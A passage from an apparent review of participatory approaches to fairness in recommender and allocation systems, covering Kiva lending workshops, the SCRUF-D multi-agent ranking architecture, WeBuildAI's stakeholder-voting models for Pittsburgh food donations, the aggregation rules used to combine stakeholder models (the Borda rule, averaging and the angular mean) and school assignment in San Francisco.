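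The workshops led to a table of proposed indicators. Those for respectful treatment include borrowers' characteristics, the emotion in their photographs and the depth of information that lenders receive. Those for procedure include the share of users who search for loans compared with the share who rely on recommendations. Those for distribution include the risk to lenders compared with the impact on borrowers, and feedback on whether people think the outcomes are fair.

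Much of the discussion did not make it into the table. Kiva could find out whether smiling borrowers get funded faster, but that would not show whether a borrower feels the site has portrayed her with respect. Participants agreed that perceptions matter but struggled to say how to collect them. They also could not predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. One employee suggested starting with a weight for each factor and then experimenting.

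When each workshop chose three key indicators, the most popular were the funding rates of loans that are about to expire or nearly complete, and lender conversion, which roughly means how many visitors become regular lenders. An ordinary company would track conversion even without a workshop. Staff chose it because more lenders mean more money for borrowers, but it measures borrowers' welfare only indirectly. Borrowers might have chosen differently, but they did not take part because including people around the world raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from recruiting lenders.

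Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues want Kiva's departments to look at the same indicators and discuss what to change. They do not intend the indicators to settle arguments. They have shared their findings with Kiva and plan to build a dashboard, but the workshops did not change any rankings.

### Several kinds of fairness in one ranking

With a dashboard, people have to balance the indicators themselves. Members of the same research group have also designed a software architecture, SCRUF-D, that does some of the balancing each time a user arrives. It represents each fairness concern as an "agent", a small program with its own measure of fairness and preferences among items. It first selects which agents will influence the current list (allocation), then combines their preferences with the recommender's predictions (aggregation).

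The three loans above can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Kiva sets up one agent for neglected regions and another for loans about to expire. For allocation, the software looks at the last 100 places in recommendation lists:

| Agent | Target | Actual | Shortfall | Fit with this lender | Shortfall × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected regions | 20 places | 10 places | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
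| Expiring loans | 30 places | 27 places | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The fit is high for regions because this lender has funded loans in many countries. If the rule is to admit only the agent with the highest product, the regional agent is admitted and the other is left out for now.

As an example of aggregation, suppose the regional agent can add 0.10 to the score of any loan from a neglected region. The Moldovan mechanic's loan rises from 0.66 to 0.76 and overtakes the farmer's, which scores 0.74, while the seamstress's stays first with 0.80. Once neglected regions reach their target, the agent stops adding the bonus and the mechanic's loan returns to third place. A fixed bonus for Moldovan loans would continue whether or not the region was still below its target.

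Besides adding scores, the designers tried voting methods, including Borda, which awards points according to each item's position in a ranking, and methods that compare items two at a time. Unlike a sum of scores, a vote between two items doesn't reflect how far apart their scores are. Suppose the mechanic's loan is also about to expire, and the recommender and both agents each have one vote. Both agents prefer the mechanic to the seamstress, so he beats her by two votes to one, whether her predicted appeal is 0.67 or 0.99.

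Tests on stored data show that one ranking can serve several definitions of fairness at once. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) reviews two studies of SCRUF-D and its extensions, and reports that fairness and accuracy conflicted in both, with the balance between them depending on the aggregation rule. The later study combined fairness definitions that differ in their logic and tested them on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Neither study shows that any borrower would be better off, and the MovieLens test could not, because film ratings contain no information about borrowers.

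The same 2026 paper leaves a comparison between its method and SCRUF-D for later work, because it would have required designing and calibrating a separate function for every fairness concern on each of four data sets. For Kiva, somebody would have to decide that neglected regions deserve 20 places in 100, which regions count as neglected, and how many points an agent may add. The architecture has a place for staff or borrowers to enter such decisions, but its designers' tests don't depend on stakeholders having made them.

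### Creators and daters write their own metrics

At Kiva, employees spoke on behalf of the people whose loans the site recommends. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) spoke to providers directly, in four online focus groups with 13 people in total. Six post content on platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, and seven use dating apps, where a person's own profile is the recommended item.

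Each group went through four activities. Participants first described how they thought the algorithm worked, then recalled times when it had treated them fairly or unfairly. Next, they agreed on a platform they all knew and wrote fairness goals and a definition of fairness for it. Finally, they each devised at least one metric, stating what data it needed, which groups it would compare and what result would count as fair enough. The researchers deliberately offered no definition of fairness. Participants found the task difficult because they did not know how the algorithms worked, and one creator found it "hard to say what is unfair, just what feels unfair".

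The two kinds of provider, creators and dating app users, had nearly opposite complaints. Creators wanted more exposure, and felt that platforms favoured large accounts or hid their posts without explanation. Dating app users were often shown too much to the wrong people. Two participants kept receiving likes from men although their settings excluded men, and another received a racist message from somebody outside his stated preferences. A company that treated exposure as a benefit everywhere would make the problem worse for dating app users.

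Some of the metrics, and what they leave out, are as follows:

| Complaint | Proposed metric | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Small accounts go unnoticed | Share of a feed that comes from accounts with few followers | Whether the posts are any good |
| Platforms suppress some groups of creators | Average exposure of each demographic group, within 5% of the others | Differences between creators in the same group |
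| Apps show profiles to people the user has ruled out | Number of categorically incompatible profiles shown | Abuse from people who do match the settings |
| Apps pigeonhole people by their past swipes | At least 50% diversity in each user's recommended profiles | Which differences between people count |

Even a metric that looks exact can be ambiguous. Suppose one demographic group's posts reach 10% of their potential audience on average, and another group's reach 14%. The gap of 4 percentage points passes a 5% test. But the second group gets 40% more exposure than the first, which fails the test if 5% means a relative difference. The creator who proposed this threshold probably had an outcome in mind, and an engineer who received only the formula could miss it.

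After about an hour of thinking about metrics, the participants spotted several problems themselves. Two asked how anyone could choose a cut-off that wasn't arbitrary. One worried that developers would stop listening to users' experiences once the number looked good. Another saw that an app could meet its target by driving away the users it serves badly, which is another example of Goodhart's law. If 100 users belong to a minority and the app serves 20 of them badly, the group's average improves when those 20 leave.

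Some conflicts had no technical solution. An illustrator thought fairness required a ban on AI-generated art, because it draws on artists' work without their consent. Another participant in the same group made AI-generated art and thought suppressing it would be unfair. Some of the dating app users wanted more varied recommendations to counter discrimination, while others pointed out that variety can show transgender users to people who will abuse them. Smith and colleagues add that an app may sometimes have good reason to override users' stated preferences when those are discriminatory.

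These groups identified unwanted exposure as a harm, explained why it hurts and recognised how a company might game the remedy. A classifier that takes a single profile as input cannot detect this harm, because it arises from the pairing of a profile with a viewer. With 13 participants, most of them white women, the study cannot establish how common each concern is. It also ended with the design of metrics, and nobody computed them on real data or used them to change a feed.

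### Ranking values before the system exists

Changing an established platform is difficult, and two European projects considered values while their recommenders were still being designed. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender Systems Evaluation Metrics*, by Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, describes work on a planned recommender for Monasterium.net, a digital archive of historical documents. The researchers identified stakeholders, including archives, digitisation services, researchers, publishers and funding bodies. They then held 60-minute discussions with five groups of five experts about values, trade-offs and evaluation.

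The experts wanted explanations for recommendations, fair treatment of different collections, and unexpected finds. All three depend on more than the document itself. A charter that surprises one historian may be one that another has studied for years, and a collection can only be over- or under-represented across many recommendations. The experts also judged a recommendation by what it contributed to their research in the months after they clicked on it.

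The researchers derived eight metrics from the discussions, two for each of four stages of a scholar's work. The discovery metrics are the quality of the research path and the representation of collections. The interaction metrics are suitability to the context and the effectiveness of user controls. The integration metrics are relevance weighted by the documents' metadata and insight into how documents relate. The impact metrics are use in research and the alignment of values across stakeholders. These names preserve much of what the experts said, but they don't define how to calculate the metrics. "Research path quality" could mean that a historian found the right charter quickly, or that she took a detour and found something better. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues list as next steps turning the metrics into working measures, implementing them and validating them with users, so there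 was no live ranking to change.

In *Project HERMES*, the Slovak research institute KInIT paid more attention to who should take part. The team sorted stakeholders by how strongly a recommender affects their values and how much influence they have over its design. It gave priority in the workshops to groups that were strongly affected but had little influence. This addresses a weakness of the Kiva studies, in which the people with the most at stake were the hardest to include.

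The team based its list of 31 values on one that Stray and colleagues had compiled. Participants rated each value on a five-point scale, which gave a top ten for each stakeholder group. In workshops, participants then worked through scenarios, discussed where values clashed and proposed solutions. The project derived norms from values, design requirements from norms, and technical solutions from requirements. As a hypothetical example, the value of autonomy might lead to the norm that users can correct what a system infers about them. The requirement might be that a correction takes effect the next time the feed loads, and the solution might be a page where users can delete inferred interests.

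The groups had different priorities. Business stakeholders stressed the organisation's goals and efficiency, while external stakeholders stressed well-being, effects on society and ethical safeguards. Developers leaned towards values they could turn into specifications, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability, and often found the wider social concerns difficult. If developers translate the values into specifications, external stakeholders' values are the most likely to be lost, even when they have had a full say in the workshop.

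A fixed list makes groups easy to compare but, like Meta's survey of bad experiences, it can miss new concerns. The dating app users, who started from their own experiences, raised the danger of being shown to the wrong people. Someone rating "safety" from one to five might have had the same danger in mind, but the rating would not reveal it. A top ten also gives only an order, so it can show that a group ranks well-being above efficiency but not how much efficiency its members would give up for it.

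KInIT does not report that the project changed any deployed ranking. Its researchers also examined five publications on recommenders that pursue several objectives at once, and found that teams had reused one another's code and evaluation procedures, along with their errors in logic and implementation. The studies appeared to confirm one another because they shared these errors. Stakeholders who have agreed on a balance between several values could therefore choose an algorithm based on published results and still not get that balance.

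## Food donation matching in Pittsburgh: stakeholders' models vote

The workshops at Kiva and in Project HERMES revealed which values people held, but little about how much of one value they would give up for another. A ranking formula needs numbers for these trade-offs. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues described a way to get them. They built a small statistical model of each stakeholder's judgement and had the models vote on every decision. Stray and colleagues used this food donation project in 2021 as their one worked example of participation.

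The project's partner was 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food that is about to expire, it calls the non-profit. A dispatcher on its staff picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer who has signed up through an app drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often did what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations.

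412 Food Rescue wanted software that would lighten this work and distribute food more fairly. Lee and colleagues took fairness to mean giving more to recipients in greater need, and efficiency to mean short trips. These aims conflict because many donors are in wealthier areas, where the nearest recipients tend to be better off. The organisation lacked a way to decide how much extra travel was justified to reach recipients in greater need. A single-issue classifier could not help with this, since poverty rates and travel times are already numbers.

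For each donation, the resulting recommender ranks the organisations that could take the food and shows the top twelve to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

### Twenty-three people and eight factors

The 23 participants were three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (A couple who took part together counted as one volunteer.) The three employees were all the staff who oversaw the matching, and the other participants had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. All but one of the participants were white. The work took a year. Fifteen people completed all four or five of their individual sessions, and eight left after the first one or two because their schedules or jobs had changed. Some participants also attended a workshop.

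Earlier interviews about fair allocation had given the researchers a list of things that stakeholders thought relevant. They kept eight that people mentioned often and that had reliable data:

- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of clients the recipient serves each month
- access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the median household income there
- the poverty rate there
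- the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation
- the number of donations it has had in the past three months
- whether the food is common, like bread, or less common, like meat

Interviewees had also cared about how quickly an organisation can hand out food, but the eight factors did not include this. The researchers also left out organisations' addresses and types, because participants might have guessed the clients' race, gender or age from them.

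### Learning a person's weights from comparisons

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. Every question described two randomly generated recipients in terms of the eight factors and asked which should get the donation. Suppose that two pantries differ only in these respects:

| | Travel time | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near pantry | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Far pantry | 30 minutes | 40% |

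The software assumes that the participant gives each pantry a utility, which is a weighted sum of its factors. Here "utility" means benefit to the community as the participant sees it. (In school assignment, by contrast, families rank schools for their own children.) Both factors can reach 60, so dividing them by 60 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. For a participant whose weights are −1 for travel time and 2 for poverty, the utilities are:

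near pantry: (−1 × 10/60) + (2 × 10/60) = 0.17

far pantry: (−1 × 30/60) + (2 × 40/60) = 0.83

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each utility before comparing them. With the amount of noise assumed in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Procaccia, 2026), a gap of 0.67 means this participant would choose the far pantry about 75% of the time.

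Given a person's answers, the software finds the weights that make those answers most probable. Someone who repeatedly sends food on long trips to poor neighbourhoods gets a large weight for poverty and a small one for travel time.

Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones. A weighted sum can't express this, because a single weight for size can only favour larger organisations or smaller ones. Lee and colleagues tried formulas that allow a peak in the middle. These matched the shape of people's preferences better but predicted their answers slightly less well, probably because each person had answered too few questions to estimate the extra weights accurately. The researchers kept the weighted sum, which is also easier to explain, so the final models couldn't represent this preference.

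In the second session, 15 participants wrote a scoring rule by hand. They gave points to different levels of each factor, tried the rule on a few comparisons and adjusted it. Afterwards, 13 participants chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

The third session compared the two models. Each participant had answered 50 new comparisons beforehand. A researcher showed the participant graphs of both models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every case in which the models' choices differed from each other or from the participant's answers. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model as the better representation of their beliefs, and five chose their own rule.

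The learned models correctly predicted between 56% and 94% of a participant's new answers, and the hand-written rules between 68% and 92%. Across the 14 people with results for both, the learned models averaged 83% and the rules 78%, while guessing would score 50%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned models, because many participants had retrained them after writing their rules. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy was low when people said they were applying their own rules inconsistently, so a low score may reflect an unsettled opinion as much as a poor model.

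The final algorithm used all 23 learned or chosen models, including those of the eight people who left early. Their models predicted answers held back from training about as well as the others did, at 82% on average. But those eight people missed the third session, so they had no chance to see what their models had learned and object to it.

### The way of asking changed the answers

One employee of 412 Food Rescue expressed different values depending on how she was asked. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of her daily work and paid most attention to practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote a rule, she gave priority to income and poverty. She recognised the difference when she saw the two models, and described the rule as more idealistic. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered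 most in practice.

Many participants found the comparisons emotional because the invented recipients reminded them of real ones. One volunteer called writing a rule "robotic", while a food pantry employee found it easier because it took the emotion out. The volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones in the comparisons, but decided while writing the rule that size should not count.

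A shelter director chose his own rule over the model learned from his comparisons, although the model predicted 90% of his new answers and the rule only 76%. He believed that a policy should come from principles, and he did not trust the answers he had given case by case. He saw the mismatch between the rule and his answers as a reason to change the answers, so he did not count the model's better predictions in its favor.

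His choice exposes the assumption in most preference elicitation that a model represents somebody's values well if it predicts their choices well. It also means that whoever picks the method has some influence over the result. A group that only wrote rules might have produced an algorithm that gave poverty more weight than one it built through comparisons alone. The evidence comes from interviews with a few people, all of whom did the comparisons first, so practice may explain part of the change. Mock-ups had helped UTOPIA's graphical workers express what they knew, but in Pittsburgh concrete cases also drew an employee back towards her routine.

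Lee and colleagues used both methods and let each participant choose between the results. They wanted people to go back and forth between cases and principles until the two were consistent, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This takes several hours per person, which is feasible for 15 people who are willing to return.

### How the models vote

When a donation comes in, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. Each model gives a recipient one point for every recipient it ranks lower, so with three recipients, its first choice gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its last gets 0. The software adds up the points from all the models, and the recipient with the most comes first.

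All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46 votes out of 100 to the staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. They reasoned that the staff know the whole operation, while donors have no further role once the food has left the building. Donors agreed that they should have the fewest votes, or tie for the fewest. The software divides each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three employees has about 15 votes, each of the eight recipient representatives has 3, and each of the six donors has just under 2.

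Suppose three organisations, A, B and C, could take a donation, and everyone within a stakeholder group ranks them the same way. Staff rank them A, B, C. Recipients and donors rank them C, B, A, and volunteers rank them B, A, C.

| Group | Votes | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 19 | 38 | 0 |
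| Donors | 11 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 111 | 119 | 70 |

B wins because no group puts it last, although only the volunteers put it first. If only first choices counted, A would win with the staff's 46 votes. If each group had 25 votes, B would still win with a total of 125, but C would move up to second with 100 and A would drop to last with 75.

In this example, A overtakes B once the staff have more than 50 votes, so their 46 are slightly too few to decide the result alone. But dispatchers, who are part of the staff, also choose among the top twelve recipients, so the group with the most votes also makes the final choice. Almost all participants welcomed this human check because a dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data. One employee gave the example of a recipient that loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

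The researchers chose the Borda rule partly because it can tolerate the models' mistakes. Procaccia's lecture outlines a theorem that if two options are far enough apart in their true Borda scores, errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to swap them. Participants mostly liked the rule, and several compared it to democratic voting. But three found it hard to think of an alternative, and the shelter director said he was fine with it because he didn't know what else one could do. The participants thus had "power over" their own weights and the groups' weights in the ranking, while the researchers decided that there would be a vote and how to count it.

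In the fourth session, participants saw their own model beside the average model of each group. Every participant's model took both need and efficiency into account and favoured poorer neighbourhoods and those with less access to food. Staff models weighted travel time and the date of the last donation much more heavily than anything else, while the other groups' models spread their weight fairly evenly over all the factors except size.

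This session gave the most telling evidence that participation captures values an operator would miss. The staff had assumed that volunteers wanted short trips above all. Some did, but others gave recipients' needs as much weight as trip length. One employee concluded that she had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained. The staff also discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. If the designers had consulted only the staff, they would probably have built the mistaken assumption about volunteers into the algorithm.

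Participants in the final interviews said that being included made the algorithm and 412 Food Rescue seem fairer and more trustworthy. Their interviewers had built the system, and one donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the researchers. But one volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and food access, trusted the organisation less after she saw everyone's models and how little these factors counted for the staff.

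### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the voting models on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue had placed between March and August 2018. For each donation, the software picked a recipient from up to 380 organisations, and the researchers compared its picks with the dispatchers' real decisions.

| | Voting models | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 42 | 68 |
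| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 20% | about 5% |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Median household income there | $40,275 | $42,255 |

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, if every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, if one organisation gets them all. Picking recipients at random gave an index of 32, so it would have spread the food more evenly than the voting models did. But random selection doesn't account for need, whereas the models sent more food to poorer neighbourhoods.

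The models did better than the dispatchers on both need and distance, even though these two aims were supposed to conflict. They could improve on both because the dispatchers had not been carefully trading one off against the other. Lee and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution partly to dispatchers' tendency to think of organisations they had recently served. Almost any systematic calculation might have improved on the dispatchers' choices.

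The test was also a simulation. It treated every organisation as willing to accept a donation unless the organisation was closed or did not take that type of food. In practice, dispatchers have to reach someone. According to *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, an account by Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, a donation on a busy day might go to the first organisation that picks up the phone, which favours those with staff to answer it. Even if an algorithm ranks a small pantry first, the food will go elsewhere if the pantry's volunteers are out.

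Most importantly for judging participation, Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one designed without stakeholders. Yuan, Lo and colleagues built such an algorithm for the same organisation in *Efficiency and Fairness of Food Rescue Platforms* (2019), choosing the definition of fairness themselves. Their algorithm keeps a running total for each recipient and considers only recipients to which a volunteer is likely to deliver, giving the next donation to the one with the lowest total. The totals reset to zero once every recipient has reached a set amount.

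In a simulation using data from 2018, their algorithm spread donations far more evenly than the dispatchers had. The standard deviation of the number of donations per recipient was between 1.4 and 5.8, depending on the settings, compared with 47.2 for the dispatchers' decisions. The recipient with the fewest donations got between 6 and 25, instead of none. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Lee and colleagues, because the data included many regular deliveries scheduled in advance. But they show that a more even distribution doesn't require participation.

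Yuan and colleagues did not measure poverty or distance, so their algorithm may do worse on both. Nobody has published a proper comparison, which would run an engineer's guess at sensible weights for the eight factors on the same 1,760 donations. If the results matched those of the voting models, participation would have made the algorithm more acceptable to the people involved without changing who gets the food.

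### The people who eat the food, and the tool that went live

Pantry and shelter clients did not build models or vote. Lee and colleagues say this was partly because clients in earlier interviews generally didn't know how the food reached them, so they could not easily judge the effects on drivers or donors. 412 Food Rescue also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf, much as Kiva's employees had spoken for borrowers.

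The first reason is weaker than the second, because clients could have learned about the process just as the other participants learned about algorithms. The researchers later said they planned to teach and recruit clients. A client might also have raised concerns that the eight factors leave out, such as whether the food suits the people who receive it or arrives on a day when they can collect it.

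Lee and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they would deploy the system next. They had already built its interface into the software that 412 Food Rescue used to manage its contacts. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue use a related tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero listed among its platform updates for 2024. Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI project, took part in the research behind this tool, but public descriptions of it do not mention stakeholders' models or a vote.

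Suggested Nonprofits first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food. It then moves others up the list if they are close to the donor or have not received anything for a while, the two factors that the staff's models weighted most. Food Rescue Hero's researchers had also identified food insecurity as relevant, but the tool did not use it because the available data did not cover everywhere the platform operates. So the ranking that Food Rescue Hero described did not favour neighbourhoods with more poverty and less access to food, although every participant's model did.

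The tool may still have made distribution more even. Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, reports in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the launch. She does not say over what period or how much total deliveries grew. Sites with unusually few deliveries in one period also tend to get more in the next, regardless of the software.

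412 Food Rescue seems never to have used the voting models to run its service. In a 2026 lecture, Procaccia still presented only the simulation and the interface. A field trial would have been possible, because 412 Food Rescue has taken part in one for a different recommender, which chooses the volunteers to notify about a delivery. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that this recommender significantly increased the rate at which volunteers claimed deliveries in a randomised trial.

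### When the majority always wins

WeBuildAI keeps each person's model separate and has the models vote on each donation. A simpler approach is to average everyone's weights once and use the resulting formula for every decision. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging can give a minority less than its share of influence, or none.

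For example, the Pittsburgh participants disagreed about organisation size. Suppose that 70% of people want large organisations to come first, 30% want small ones first, and nobody cares about anything else. With weights of +1 and −1, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Only the order counts, so a weight of 0.4 produces the same ranking as a weight of 1. Large organisations come first every time, and the 30% have no effect on the ranking. The Borda rule gives the same result here.

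Most disagreements are less extreme. To study them, Feffer and colleagues treat each person's weights as an arrow whose direction determines the ranking. Two people agree on every pair of items if their arrows point the same way, and on none if the arrows point in opposite directions. For angles in between, the share of pairs on which they disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees, provided that the items are spread evenly in all directions. A group that cares only about short trips and a group that cares only about poverty are 90 degrees apart, so they disagree on half of all pairs.

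For a minority of 30%, this geometry gives the following results. The last column shows a rule called the angular mean.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed pairs | Disputes the minority wins under the average | Disputes the minority wins under the angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 30% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 30% |

An average gives the minority less as the groups disagree more, which is when the minority most needs protection. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the angular mean as a remedy. The ordinary average is the arrow that minimizes the total squared straight-line distance to everyone's arrows, while the angular mean minimizes the total squared angle to them. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, the angular mean lies 30% of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. If the majority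 cares only about short trips and the minority only about poverty, the average gives poverty 0.43 points of weight for every point given to short trips, and the angular mean gives it 0.51.

Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, a group with a given share of the votes will in the long run agree with the collective ranking on at least that share of all pairs. Agreement depends on angles, so they had to show, for example, that a group with 30% of the votes is never more than 126 degrees (70% of 180) from the angular mean. If it were farther away, moving the mean to the other side of the group's arrow, along the circle that runs through both, would reduce the total squared angle. This is impossible because the angular mean already has the smallest possible total.

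The guarantee assumes that items are spread evenly in all directions, but real neighbourhoods with high poverty also have low incomes. The rule still remained proportional when the researchers tested it on other distributions. The guarantee also applies only on average over many decisions. Baharav and colleagues proved that no fixed formula of this kind can be proportional within every batch of items. For example, if two directly opposed groups have to rank just two pantries, one group must lose completely. The shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

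The angular mean also protects the minority in a rather strange way when groups are directly opposed. In the example of organisation size, it would put a weight of 0.59 on size and 0.81 on some other factor that neither group cares about. That factor then works like a lottery, which small organisations sometimes win. The guaranteed share of 30% is also low. A randomly shuffled list agrees with anybody on about half of all pairs, so the guarantee mainly protects people from being overruled repeatedly.

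Baharav and colleagues tried several rules on 19 models from the food rescue project, giving each model an equal vote. They then repeated the test with only the two factors that divided the participants most. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often the worst-served participant agreed with the collective ranking.

| Rule | All seven factors in the data | The two most divisive factors |
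|---|---|---|
| Average | 58% | 10% |
| Angular mean | 58% | 15% |
| Borda | 58% | 9% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 58% | 30% |

Proportional Sequential Borda picks the Borda winner for first place. Before filling the next place, it reduces the votes of the people who contributed most to that win. It protects minorities better than the angular mean and works within each batch, but it can't be expressed as one fixed set of weights.

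With all the factors included, the choice of rule made almost no difference, because the participants largely agreed. The objection therefore does little to weaken WeBuildAI's results in Pittsburgh. It would matter much more on a social network, where people may want opposite things. Recruitment may partly explain the agreement, since every participant already gave time, food or work to the same cause. Despite this agreement, the worst-served participant agreed with the result only slightly more often than with a random list.

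These tests assume that people state their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also considered groups that exaggerate to shift the average toward their own preferences. They proved that the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel out the minority, so if the groups' responses to each other reach a stable point, the majority wins every dispute. Lee and colleagues think manipulation is unlikely in their system, because each person's model influences many future decisions that the person can't foresee. That is plausible for 23 people who met the researchers in person. Manipulation is a bigger concern for services that take ratings from the public, such as Tournesol and Community Notes. Feffer and colleagues note that the Borda rule doesn't necessarily prevent strategic voting.

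Feffer and colleagues also considered other rules. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in their two-group case the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random and using that person's weights is proportional and rewards honesty, but few people would accept it for an important decision. They doubt that a better formula is enough, and want ways for people with conflicting values to discuss them.

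All these rules take each group's share of the votes as given. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should decide these shares democratically too, for instance through a council that deliberates with advice from experts. WeBuildAI did this in part, because the shares came from the participants' own proposals. But only people already in the project could make proposals, and they divided the 100 votes among the four groups the researchers had recruited. Pantry clients had no share, so a rule proportional to votes guarantees them nothing.

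## School assignment: what stated preferences leave out

US school districts can show what happens when an institution optimises for stated preferences year after year, which the Pittsburgh project can't. Many districts ask families to rank public schools, then use an algorithm to assign the places. This is a matching system rather than a recommender, because each child gets one place that nobody else can have. But designers of participatory recommenders also ask people what they want in a form software can process, then optimise for the answers.

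New York City introduced this kind of assignment for its high schools in 2003. San Francisco followed in 2011, hoping for fairer access to good schools and more diverse classrooms. By 2018, families were frustrated, classrooms had become less diverse, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

### From rankings to places

The software uses each family's ranking, the number of places at each school and a set of priorities, such as priority for children whose siblings already attend. A lottery breaks ties. In Deferred Acceptance, a common method, every child applies to their first choice. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and turns the rest away. Those children apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone with lower priority, and this continues until no more children are turned away.

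San Francisco uses a variant of another method, Top-Trading Cycles, which lets children trade priorities. If one child has top priority at school A but prefers B, and another has top priority at B but prefers A, each gets the school they prefer.

In theory, families cannot get a better place under either method by misstating their ranking, but parents tried anyway. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) combined 13 interviews with online discussions and data on 4,594 kindergarten applicants in San Francisco, and found widespread strategic behaviour, distrust and stress.

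Even when families rank schools honestly and the algorithm works perfectly, school assignment can fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose a city has two schools with 100 places each. Hill School has more money and better results, and 100 well-off families live nearby. Valley School is across the city, near 100 poorer families, and no bus connects the two areas. The well-off families rank Hill first. The poorer families can't take a five-year-old across the city before work, so they rank Valley first. Every child gets their first choice, but the schools are as segregated as the neighbourhoods.

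### When everyone gets their first choice

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income even if the district could have given every child their first choice. They conclude that satisfying individual preferences over scarce places can work against distributive justice (fairness in who gets what). They also criticize WeBuildAI, but accept that its method can build trust where stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources.

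They dispute three assumptions behind such methods, one of which is that people already have fixed preferences that the software only has to collect. San Francisco parents could choose among 72 elementary schools, and many relied on tours and on what other parents said. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools, which often had more white, well-off pupils. A ranking formed this way partly reflects what a family's social circle prefers.

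Another assumption is that a ranking contains everything relevant about what a family needs. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in under-resourced neighbourhoods so that children would not have to leave their communities to get them, but families cannot express that by ranking existing schools. The council also reported that Black pupils faced racism in diverse classrooms, so a place at a sought-after school was not worth the same to every child.

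The remaining assumption is that adding up individual preferences gives the best result for the group. San Francisco gave priority to children from areas with low test scores. Most eligible children got their first choice, yet many still went to under-served schools. Priority only helps families that are able and willing to use it.

This is a strong argument against treating the share of families who get their first choice as a measure of fairness, but a weaker one against asking for preferences at all. Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, quotes results from Lo and colleagues, who worked with the district from 2019 and simulated several policies using past applications. District-wide choice could reduce segregation more than policies that restricted families to zones if schools reserved places for particular groups and gave priority by distance, but assignments became less predictable.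 No policy was best on all four of diversity, proximity, choice and predictability. Families still submitted rankings in these simulations, but the district no longer optimised only for those rankings.

### How the form shapes the answer

Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023), in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, combined two years of research in San Francisco and Oakland. In San Francisco they interviewed 13 parents, and in Oakland they interviewed 10 parents and four people who help families with enrolment. The San Francisco sample included few marginalised families, so in Oakland the researchers sought out low-income families, families of colour and people with limited English. The interviews can reveal obstacles but can't show how common they are.

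The researchers use "preference language" to mean what a form lets people compare and how. A ranked list of schools is one preference language, and WeBuildAI's pairwise comparisons over eight factors are another. The researchers judge a preference language by three properties.

**Expressiveness** is the range of needs people can communicate. A ranked list shows which schools a family prefers but not why, and clicks leave out reasons too. One Oakland parent learned to drive because the bus to school took so long, but a ranked list of schools wouldn't show that. If few poor families rank a well-resourced school, a district may assume they haven't heard of it and send them information when they need transport.

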